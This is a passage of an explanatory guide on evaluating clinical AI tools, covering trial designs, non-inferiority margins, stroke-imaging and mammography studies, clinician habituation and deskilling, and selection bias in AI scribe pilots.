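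This design requires a larger trial. Detecting the rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 patients in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total, before any allowance for clustering. Detecting the interaction takes about 4,700. A hospital that would never install an alert without a planned response can leave out the alert-only group and randomise wards to usual care, the protocol, or the protocol with the alert.

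Another way to isolate the algorithm's effect is to give all staff the same training and protocol and have the software hide a random half of its alerts. The software still records the hidden alerts, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The hospital then compares flagged patients whose alerts appeared with those whose alerts stayed hidden. Because the software chooses which alerts to hide at random, any systematic difference between the two groups comes from showing the alert.

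Recording the hidden scores also reduces the number of admissions the trial requires. Suppose an alert flags 20% of admitted patients and cuts their mortality from 10% to 8%, while 1% of the other patients die. Comparing only flagged patients requires about 6,400 of them, or 32,000 admissions in total. Without the hidden scores, the hospital would have to compare all patients. Their mortality would be 2.8% without the alert and 2.4% with it, and detecting that difference would require about 50,000 admissions.

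With this design, staff who are used to alerts may take the absence of one as reassurance. A nurse might check a patient less often because no alert has appeared, which would not happen on a ward that never had the tool. Hiding alerts would then harm patients and make the tool look better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi also show that randomising single decisions gives biased results when experience with the tool changes how clinicians handle later patients. Randomising whole wards or clinicians, and hiding every alert for some of them, avoids most of these problems.

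Both designs compare assisted clinicians with unassisted ones. For a tool that could do part of the job alone, such as an image reader, it is also useful to measure the model's performance alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed six clinical study settings in which clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. An AI tool can therefore improve on current practice even though clinicians don't get the full benefit of its accuracy.

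### Splitting an effect into its paths

A hospital may also want to know how a tool helped. **Mediation analysis** divides the tool's effect in two:

total effect = effect through the intermediate step + remaining effect

In a hypothetical randomised trial, a sepsis alert raises the share of patients treated within an hour from 60% to 70% and lowers mortality from 15% to 13%. Mortality in the trial is five percentage points lower among patients treated within an hour than among those treated later. Faster treatment reached an extra ten patients in every 100, so it accounts for 10% of five points, or half a point, of the two-point fall in mortality. The remaining 1.5 points would have come from other things the alert prompted, such as closer observation.

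The researchers randomised wards to the alert, which supports the estimate of a two-point total effect. They did not randomise patients to fast or slow antibiotics, so the share of that effect attributed to antibiotics does not rest on randomisation. The five-point difference may therefore overstate or understate the benefit of fast treatment, for the same reasons as the comparison of prompt and slow responses to TREWS alerts. If the true benefit were ten points, antibiotics would explain half of the total effect instead of a quarter.

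Researchers can adjust for recorded severity and staffing, and calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Randomising the intermediate step as well is safer, and a factorial trial can do this when the step is a protocol. The rough check from the COMPOSER example also applies here. If the tool reduced deaths only through faster antibiotics, they would have to save one in five of the extra patients treated on time.

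The same reasoning helps in interpreting a trial that finds no clinical effect. Wang and Baiocchi assume that an algorithm's advice can affect the patient only through the clinician's decision. If decisions did not change, the trial provides little evidence about whether the advice was good, since the software may have delivered it too late or in an unhelpful form.

### Stroke imaging in Gothenburg

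Stroke-imaging tools are meant to help patients by saving time, and researchers have estimated how much that time helps. In many severe strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can often remove it with a catheter, in a procedure called thrombectomy. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) covers 970 patients who had a thrombectomy at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, Sweden, between June 2021 and May 2024. In June 2022, Sahlgrenska and the six smaller stroke hospitals in its region started using Brainomix 360 Stroke, software that marks bleeding, damaged tissue and clots on brain scans and maps blood flow. The neurologist on call can see the results in an app.

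The adjusted median time from the first scan to groin puncture fell from 47 minutes in the year before the launch to 36 in the first year after it and 35 in the second. Most of the improvement was among patients transferred from smaller hospitals, whose median fell from 120 minutes to 99. At Sahlgrenska itself, the time fell significantly only during working hours.

Faster image processing accounts for only about one of the 12 minutes, since the blood-flow maps were ready six minutes after the scan instead of seven. Even that minute is uncertain, because the researchers timed the maps' arrival in the hospital's image archive before the launch and in the new app after it. The other 11 minutes came later, during the decision or the transfer. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that specialists who could see the images immediately needed fewer phone calls. They also considered whether quicker decisions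 had allowed ambulance crews to wait and take patients straight on to Sahlgrenska, but fewer crews did so in the final year.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had causes other than the software. Karlsson and colleagues report no other major change to the stroke workflow, but the share of patients under general anaesthesia rose from 66% to 85%, and anaesthesia can affect both the time to puncture and recovery. They adjusted for the type of anaesthesia, but clinicians choose it after the scan, so the software could have influenced their choice. If it did, the adjustment removed part of the software's effect; if not, practice was changing for other reasons during the study.

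Patients' recovery did not change significantly. About 46% had a good outcome after 90 days, meaning that they were independent or had returned to their condition before the stroke. There were 298 patients in the year before the launch and 378 in the final year. With those numbers, the smallest difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/298 + 1/378)) ≈ 0.11,

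or 11 percentage points.

Saving 12 minutes could not plausibly have produced such a difference. Legere, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, pooled five studies and found that each hour saved before thrombectomy raised the odds of living independently by 22% to 25%. If 46% of patients already live independently after treatment, saving 12 minutes would add about one more in every 100. Detecting a gain of 1.1 percentage points would take about 32,000 patients in each period, or 85 years of thrombectomies at the Gothenburg region's latest rate.

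Other estimates give the same order of magnitude:

- Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, found that the odds of independence were 8% lower for each hour of delay. That makes 12 minutes worth about 0.4 points.
- *Reducing delay to endovascular reperfusion after relocating a thrombolysis unit* measured the time from the scan to the reopening of the artery, which is closer to the interval that the Gothenburg team shortened. The odds of a better outcome were 5% lower for every ten minutes, so 12 minutes would be worth about 1.5 points.
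- *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke* found odds of independence 9% lower for each 15 minutes of delay when the clot was in a large vessel, which gives about 1.9 points. It found no benefit from speed when the clot was in a smaller branch called M2, though with only 94 such patients. About a quarter of the Gothenburg patients had M2 clots.

None of these studies randomised patients to fast or slow treatment, so all the estimates could be confounded, like the five-point difference in the sepsis example. Legere and colleagues covered only the first six hours after a stroke, but about a quarter of the Gothenburg patients had their thrombectomy later, when a delay of minutes may matter less.

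Karlsson and colleagues also calculated that the study was too small to detect the expected benefit, so it would be expected to find no significant change in outcomes even if faster treatment helped. The study gives some evidence that the workflow improved, but almost none about the clinical effect. It also included only patients who had a thrombectomy. If the software found clots that doctors would have missed, those patients may have benefited far more than they would have from being treated 12 minutes sooner. Thrombectomies rose by 27% over the study, but the design cannot show whether the software caused the increase.

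Larger time savings may improve recovery, but the time saved may not always explain the whole improvement. *Strategies to reduce delays in delivering mechanical thrombectomy for acute ischaemic stroke* cites a pooled analysis of taking patients directly to the room where doctors perform the procedure. This saved about 31 minutes, and patients were 25% more likely to be independent afterwards (95% confidence interval 2% to 53%). Based on the figures from Legere and colleagues, saving 31 minutes should raise the share of patients who are independent by about three percentage points, but a 25% increase from 46% would be more than 11 points. Some of the studies were not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of that gain.

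### The Houston trial

Houston's trial, an early randomised test of this kind of tool, had a control group but was even smaller. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, a stepped-wedge rollout of Viz.ai software at four large stroke centres in 2021 and early 2022. The software analysed scans at all four centres from the start, but alerts stayed off at each centre until its turn came. The researchers decided against randomising individual patients because they feared that doctors unsure whether an alert would arrive might treat patients less well.

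Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The main model had no term for calendar time. Adding one left the estimate almost unchanged but widened the interval to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes.

The odds ratio for independence after 90 days was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the trial could not show whether patients recovered better. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but Qiao and colleagues estimate that saving 11 minutes would lower a 31% death rate by less than half a percentage point, so the rest of the fall must have another cause. The death rates are a raw comparison of earlier patients with later ones. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that fewer of the later patients had clots in the internal carotid artery, though that difference was not statistically significant.

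When a centre switched on the alerts, its staff also gained a mobile image viewer and a group chat for each patient, after two days of training from the vendor. The 11 minutes saved are the combined effect of all these changes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think the chat helped by letting several teams prepare at once, and add that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see their response times. In Gothenburg, treatment became faster although nobody used the software's messaging feature, which suggests that chat is not essential, but that study was uncontrolled. A hospital group could measure the effect of the alerts alone by giving every centre the viewer and the chat first, then randomising the order in which the alerts go live.

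### GOLDEN BRIDGE II

A much larger trial has since found a clinical effect from a different kind of stroke tool, which analysed brain images, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals, which researchers randomised to use the system or continue with usual care. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the system had another stroke, a heart attack or a vascular death, compared with 3.9% in the others (adjusted hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur over time. The difference persisted at 12 months (4.0% compared with 5.5%).

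Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly, which one physician who rated the trial for McMaster University's KT+ service found slightly anomalous. But the system concentrated on hospital care and on preventing further events, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*. Disability after three months depends mostly on the first stroke, so preventing one event per 100 patients could reduce the disability rate by about one percentage point at most.

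It is less clear how the software affected patients. Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of the recommended items of care, and the others delivered 89.8%. Patients were eligible for between seven and eight items each, so the difference comes to about 123 extra items per 1,000 patients. There were ten or 11 fewer vascular events per 1,000 patients. If the extra items were the only cause of that reduction, one event was prevented for every 12 of them, which would be a large effect for almost any single item of stroke care. The system may also have improved choices that this measure does not capture, such as which drug a patient received. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes the trial as open-label, so staff knew which group they were in. It also describes the trial as "multifaceted", so the result reflects the whole programme and not just the software.

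The evidence for better care is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.21 (interval 1.17 to 1.26) for delivering recommended care. That interval is about as narrow as it would be if all 163,110 items of care were independent, but they came from only 77 hospitals. The result for vascular events does not have this problem, since it remained significant when the researchers compared hospitals instead of patients.

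### When the aim is to save labour

Some tools are meant to save staff time without making patients worse off. The MASAI trial tested one such tool in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading to reduce missed cancers, but that several countries are short of radiologists.

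In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

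Finding more cancers is not necessarily a clinical benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of **interval cancers**, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram was read as clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Among 105,915 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

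MASAI was designed to show **non-inferiority**, meaning that the new way of reading is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, below the limit of 1.20. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

A labour-saving tool needs such a margin because the smaller a trial is, the more likely it is to show "no significant difference" even when the tool does harm. The table applies MASAI's margin to three results.

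| Ratio of interval cancers, AI to standard reading | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), the MASAI result | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
| 0.89 (0.34 to 2.30), roughly what a trial a tenth the size would give | Inconclusive, since interval cancers could have doubled |
| 1.10 (1.02 to 1.18), invented | Non-inferior, although AI is worse |

In the last row, AI reading leads to more interval cancers, but the increase is within the margin. Whoever sets the margin therefore decides how much harm to accept in exchange for the saved labour.

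MASAI passed narrowly. The rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If the two methods had been equally good, a trial with so few interval cancers would have had only about a one-in-five chance of keeping the upper limit below 1.20. MASAI passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers, which may partly be luck.

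Reading work fell substantially in the trial. Patients were probably not much worse off, and may have been better off, though the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. How the software helped is unknown, because it both chose which mammograms got a second reader and marked suspicious areas. A factorial trial could have tested the marks separately. The trial also tested only version 1.7 of the software. In a later comparison on stored mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, so the same rule for assigning second readers would select different women.

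### Setting the margin

The non-inferiority margin should be based on the benefit lost by removing the second radiologist. Suppose that reading by one radiologist without AI would lead to 2.20 interval cancers per 1,000 women (an invented figure), compared with 1.76 for two. The second radiologist then prevents 0.44 per 1,000, and removing her would raise the rate by 25%. A margin of 25% would be useless, because a tool that replaced none of her contribution could still pass. Keeping at least half of her benefit would require a margin of about 12%.

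The next step is to convert the percentage into a number of patients. MASAI's 20% margin allows up to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 35 in a programme that screens 100,000. Clinicians, managers and patients can then discuss whether the saved reading time is worth that risk and how the programme would use the time. A wider margin may be reasonable if the programme would otherwise have to screen fewer women, but the margin should be narrow if the programme can still find enough radiologists.

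Then the hospital has to check whether it can afford the trial. Suppose it wants to test whether an AI scribe leaves clinically significant errors in no more signed notes than physicians writing by hand, who make such errors in 10% of notes. If the scribe is exactly as accurate, the number of notes to review in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ margin².

A non-inferiority margin of three percentage points requires about 1,570 notes per group, and a margin of one point requires about 14,100, before any allowance for clustering by clinician. In a hospital that writes 1,000 notes a day, a difference of three points could mean 30 more faulty notes every day. If that is unacceptable and nobody can review the 28,000 notes needed for a one-point margin, the hospital should say that its pilot cannot establish non-inferiority, rather than widen the margin to fit the budget.

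The pilot also has to show that the tool saves labour, since a scribe that is no less accurate but saves no effort is of no benefit. Staff must use the tool too. If clinicians ignore it, both groups end up working in the same way, which makes a trial less likely to show an improvement but more likely to show non-inferiority. The hospital should therefore also compare errors in notes the scribe drafted with errors in similar notes that clinicians wrote themselves, although this comparison is less fair because clinicians choose when to use the scribe.

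## How effects change as staff get used to a tool

Whatever a pilot measures, its result applies to staff with a certain amount of practice, and in a two-week pilot they have almost none. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes 66 primary care clinicians in Massachusetts who volunteered for a service in which AI drafted their notes and a virtual scribe finished them. Their after-hours work was 32.1% above its earlier level on day 10, but 41.7% below it by day 50. Evaluators who stopped at two weeks would have concluded that the service increased after-hours work. Some measures settle much sooner than others, even for the same people and the same tool. The odds of leaving a note open for two business days or more had already fallen by about two-thirds on day 10, and stayed there.

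### What changes with practice

Results usually improve as staff learn to use a tool, though sometimes slowly. In the South Korean study of fall prediction, nurses recorded almost no tailored precautions during the first year with the tool. But use can fall as the novelty wears off, as it did at UCLA, where clinicians' use of chart summaries halved within three months. People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), and that care may fade once the pilot team leaves.

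Staff's trust in the tool can also change. After many false alarms, they may start to ignore correct alerts too (alert fatigue). They may also begin accepting the tool's output without checking it (over-reliance, or automation bias). Ideally, they learn when the tool is likely to be wrong and adjust their trust accordingly. A hospital can distinguish these patterns if reviewers judge whether a sample of outputs is correct each month and record which ones staff followed.

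| Change over time | Share of correct outputs that staff follow | Share of wrong outputs that staff follow |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Falls | Falls |
| Over-reliance | Rises | Rises |
| Better-calibrated trust | Rises | Falls |

Growing reliance on a tool can make decisions better or worse. Wang and Baiocchi model a series of yes-or-no decisions in which clinicians become more likely to agree with the tool, whether it is right or wrong. If the tool is right 80% of the time, ten extra agreements correct eight wrong decisions and make two right ones wrong. But the model assumes that clinicians can't tell good advice from bad. A clinician who used to catch most of the tool's mistakes may well do worse after they stop checking.

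Loss of skill at working without the tool is the hardest effect to detect, because it shows fully only when the tool is unavailable, for example during a cyber-attack. It may also make staff worse at noticing the tool's errors.

### Four effects of exposure

Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes by distinguishing a clinician's past use of the tool from her current use. Y(past, now) is the average result at a given time, where 1 means having the tool and 0 means not having it. In an invented example, the result is the share of correct decisions.

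| Previous six months | Now | Symbol | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | Y(0, 0) | 70% |
| No tool | Tool | Y(0, 1) | 78% |
| Tool | Tool | Y(1, 1) | 74% |
| Tool | No tool | Y(1, 0) | 66% |

The four effects are differences between these rows:

- The **global effect**, τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), compares continuous use with no use at all. Here it is 74 − 70 = +4 points.
- The **immediate effect**, δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), is the effect on someone using the tool for the first time: 78 − 70 = +8 points.
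- The **habituation effect**, Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), compares an experienced user with a first-time user: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
- The **skilling effect**, λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), compares someone who has just lost the tool with someone who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative value means deskilling.

The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Y(0, 1) cancels out:

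δ + Δ = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = τ

In the example, a two-week pilot would have reported a gain of about eight points, but after six months the hospital would get a gain of only about four. The pilot would also not have shown that, when the tool is down, staff do worse than they did before it was introduced.

If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, staff may need a simpler interface, or realistic practice before they use the tool on patients. If an early benefit shrinks, the hospital could try refresher training or showing the tool's output only where it is most useful. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing staff, since the same decline could occur because staff ignore the tool or because they trust it too much.

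A benefit can also shrink for reasons unrelated to how long staff have used the tool. Suppose people who start using it in January gain eight points at first but only four by July. If colleagues who start in July gain eight, habituation explains the whole decline. If the July starters also gain only four, something else caused the decline, perhaps a different mix of patients.

### Why switching case by case misleads

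When software hides a random half of its outputs, every clinician sees about half of them, so no clinician's experience matches either full use or no use. This design therefore gives biased results if experience with the tool affects later decisions.

Suppose half the exposure produces half of the eventual change in the example above. Clinicians are right in 76% of cases with the tool (halfway between 78% and 74%) and 68% without it (halfway between 70% and 66%). The trial would show a gain of eight percentage points, when the global effect is four. Running the trial longer would not fix this, because exposure to the tool has also lowered the results in the comparison cases.

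A trial that shows staff only half the alerts can overstate or understate the benefit of full use. If alert fatigue is the only effect at work, staff who see half the alerts tire less, and the trial overstates the benefit. If staff are learning when to trust the tool, they get half the practice, and the trial understates it. In Wang and Baiocchi's fatigue model, the long-run bias is largest for a tool that is right 75% of the time, because a tool barely better than chance has little benefit to lose and one that is nearly always right causes little fatigue.

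Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the tool was withdrawn. The count is rough because an AI research tool searched for and screened the papers, and a human reviewer changed the tool's answer on this question for 36 trials. Three-quarters of the trials were laboratory or written-case experiments, many of them too short for habits to form.

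### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi add staggered stops to the staggered starts of an ordinary stepped wedge, and call the result a stepped double wedge. They randomise clinicians to have the tool throughout, never have it, get it at one of several later dates, or have it from the start and lose it at one of several dates. At each date, there are clinicians in all four rows of the example table. Comparing those who have not yet started with those who have just started gives the immediate effect, and comparing the same group with those who have just stopped gives the skilling effect.

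The design reduces precision because it spreads clinicians over many schedules. Under the researchers' formula for dividing them up, a trial with six monthly periods and 60 clinicians would have about eight who never get the tool and six who always have it. The estimate of the global effect in the last month uses only those 14 people. A parallel-group trial would use all 60, and its confidence interval would be about half as wide.

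The double wedge removes the bias of case-by-case switching but adds random error. In simulations where over-reliance grew, the double wedge had a smaller total error only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little. Few hospitals could run a trial with even 175 decision-makers. But case-by-case switching cannot separate the four effects without further assumptions about how exposure works.

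The method is also hard to carry out. The software has to follow a separate schedule for each clinician, and one patient may see several clinicians on different schedules. Colleagues influence each other's opinion of a tool, so the hospital may have to randomise its few wards instead of individual clinicians. It also has to take the tool away from people who may like it. Finally, the method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, which is a problem for language models that adapt to their users.

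A hospital that only wants an answer at six months needs just the four groups in the example table, all measured in the seventh month. With 60 clinicians, each group would have 15. If withdrawing the tool is unacceptable, the hospital can drop the group that loses it and still estimate the other three effects.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The 19 endoscopists in the study worked at four outpatient endoscopy centres in Poland, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected polyps on the video. As part of a larger trial, they switched it on or off by date, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The outcome was the adenoma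 detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

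If exposure to the AI caused the fall, the skilling effect was −6.0 points and the global effect was −3.1. Comparing AI days with other days would then show a gain of 2.9 points, even though endoscopists were finding fewer adenomas than before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such tools may have overstated the benefit in this way. But if something else lowered detection on all days, 2.9 points is the fair estimate of the AI's benefit, and the endoscopists lost no skill. Neither the 2.9-point gain nor the 3.1-point fall was statistically significant.

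The number of examinations in the study also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening colonoscopy programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that endoscopists may have been tired or short of time. Data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none. They adjusted for the reason for referral, but only by separating patients with alarm symptoms from everyone else, and the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients.

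The fall was also uneven across endoscopists and centres. Five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of it, and their combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce.

Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Osmani doubts that endoscopists with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a reallocation of skill, in which endoscopists leave spotting polyps to the AI and attend more to exposing the whole bowel lining. This reallocation is harmless only while the AI is on. In a reply printed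 with the letter, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating.

Later studies have not found a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using a different image reader, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

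| | Before | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

For the experienced group, the interval rules out a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study (odds ratio 0.69), but not a smaller one. This group's detection had not improved with the AI, so perhaps its members never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced group gained more than a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss, and three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. There was no control group.

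Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The endoscopists in Poland were still using the AI on other days, whereas those in Norway no longer had it, so the loss may be temporary. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes that explanation less convincing. Half of the examination rooms had the AI, so exposure continued in Japan too, yet unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a high detection rate kept improving without the AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at one centre and that the AI's developers were on the team. The editorial also wrongly suggests that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. Ordinary improvement over three years could mask some loss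 in the Japanese study as well.

In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. For experienced endoscopists, the evidence points more to a possible dip in performance on days without the AI than to a lasting loss of skill. Trainees, however, may never acquire the skill. In a puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), unaided performance improved by 1.32 correct answers a minute in people with easy access to AI and by 1.95 in those without it. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and logic puzzles are very different from medical work. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-assisted training improved later colonoscopies,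 but the study included only six endoscopists.

### Run-in, length and reporting

The main analysis should exclude a run-in period, like the transition period in a stepped-wedge trial. The hospital should measure this period in uses per person rather than weeks, because a nurse who gets one alert a week is still a beginner after a month. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, an average of about 21 per endoscopist, but some endoscopists will have done far fewer. The report should also include the run-in results, because every new employee will go through the same phase.

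A pilot should continue until results have levelled off, and then for about three more months. For a scribe that staff use all day, this might mean five months in total. An alert that fires rarely will need a longer pilot. In Massachusetts, fifty days was long enough to detect the early rise in after-hours work, but not to show whether the later saving lasted.

Pilots should report results by month since first use, alongside a comparison group from the same calendar months. Each month's figure must include everyone who received the tool, including those who stopped using it. Suppose 30 of 40 doctors save ten minutes a day with an AI scribe, and the other ten save nothing and stop using it. The average among the remaining users rises from 7.5 minutes to ten, although no doctor is saving more time than before.

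In the invented example of correct decisions, detecting the first-use gain from 70% to 78% takes about 470 decisions per group. Detecting the later decline from 78% to 74% takes about 1,800 per group, before any allowance for clustering. A pilot just large enough to detect a tool's initial benefit will usually be too small to detect the loss of half that benefit.

If staff will sometimes have to work without the tool, the hospital should measure their unaided performance before launch, since it cannot reconstruct that baseline later. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. For a sepsis alert, simulated cases are safer than silencing the alert on a working ward.

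## Why results shrink when a tool spreads to other staff and hospitals

Pilot participants are usually people who wanted the tool, even when the pilot runs long enough for them to settle into new habits. A rollout adds colleagues who did not ask for it, in departments with different work, older equipment and less support. AI scribes are the best-documented example, because hospitals piloted them early and have since given them to thousands of clinicians.

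### Who took part in the early scribe pilots

Sutter Health, a hospital and clinic network in northern California, hand-picked 100 clinicians for its 2024 pilot of an AI scribe. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sutter balanced the group across regions and specialties and included clinical leaders and informatics champions. If someone withdrew or left the scribe unused for most of the 30-day period, Sutter gave the licence to another clinician. This avoided paying for idle licences, but it also removed from the pilot the kind of clinician who would ignore the scribe after a rollout.

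Burnout fell slightly among the 57 clinicians who completed both surveys, but the change was not statistically significant. The share of these clinicians who reported spending an hour or less a week on notes outside clinic rose from 14% to 54%. In the logs of 92 participants, time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment, but after-hours time in the record hardly changed (38.2 minutes before, 39.8 after).

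*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger fall in burnout at Mass General Brigham. Among 265 clinicians surveyed before the pilot and 42 days into it, the share with burnout dropped from 50.6% to 29.4%. But 873 clinicians took part, and it is not known how burnout changed among the other 608. If it did not change, the number with burnout fell by 56 out of 873, or 6.4 percentage points instead of 21. Respondents were also no less likely to say they intended to leave (24.9% before, 27.2% after), which is a little surprising after such a large fall in burnout.

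Emory Healthcare, whose pilot the same paper describes, selected whole specialties. It first asked a few clinicians in a specialty to try the scribe, and invited their colleagues only after those clinicians found it helpful. Of 557 participants, 62 returned surveys that the researchers could match. Surgeons made up 40% of those 62 but only 21% of all participants.

Selection can also hide a benefit. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, by Frost, Collier and colleagues, describes a pilot at McLeod Health, a seven-hospital system in the Carolinas, that was limited to the 30% of physicians who already documented most efficiently. The clinicians in the analysis had been spending a median of only 2.8 minutes per appointment on notes, so they had little time to save, and Frost and colleagues think the pilot probably understated the benefit for slower documenters. But they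 also excluded anyone who used the scribe in 20% of encounters or fewer, which pushes the measured benefit up. After applying that rule and some data requirements, they analysed 23 of the 49 clinicians who had started.

### The five-site study

In April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published a much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, covering five US academic health systems, including Mass General Brigham and Emory. They used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 outpatient clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not. They counted everyone with access to the scribe as an adopter, even those who never switched it on.

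| Outcome | Change with access to a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation time, per 8 scheduled patient hours | −16.0 minutes | −18.3 to −13.7 |
| All time in the record, per 8 scheduled patient hours | −13.4 minutes | −17.7 to −9.1 |
| Record time outside scheduled hours, per 8 scheduled patient hours | −3.1 minutes | −6.8 to +0.5 |
| Visits per week | +0.49 | +0.17 to +0.81 |

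Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the time savings as daily, which is accurate only for clinicians who see patients eight hours a day. Many academic physicians have far fewer clinic hours. One with 20 scheduled hours a week would save 40 minutes a week on documentation, not the 80 minutes that a daily saving would imply over five workdays.

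The change in after-hours work was not statistically significant, but Rotenstein and colleagues found a significant fall when they left out Mass General Brigham or the University of California, Davis, and when they used a different estimator. The results therefore don't justify concluding that after-hours work stayed the same.

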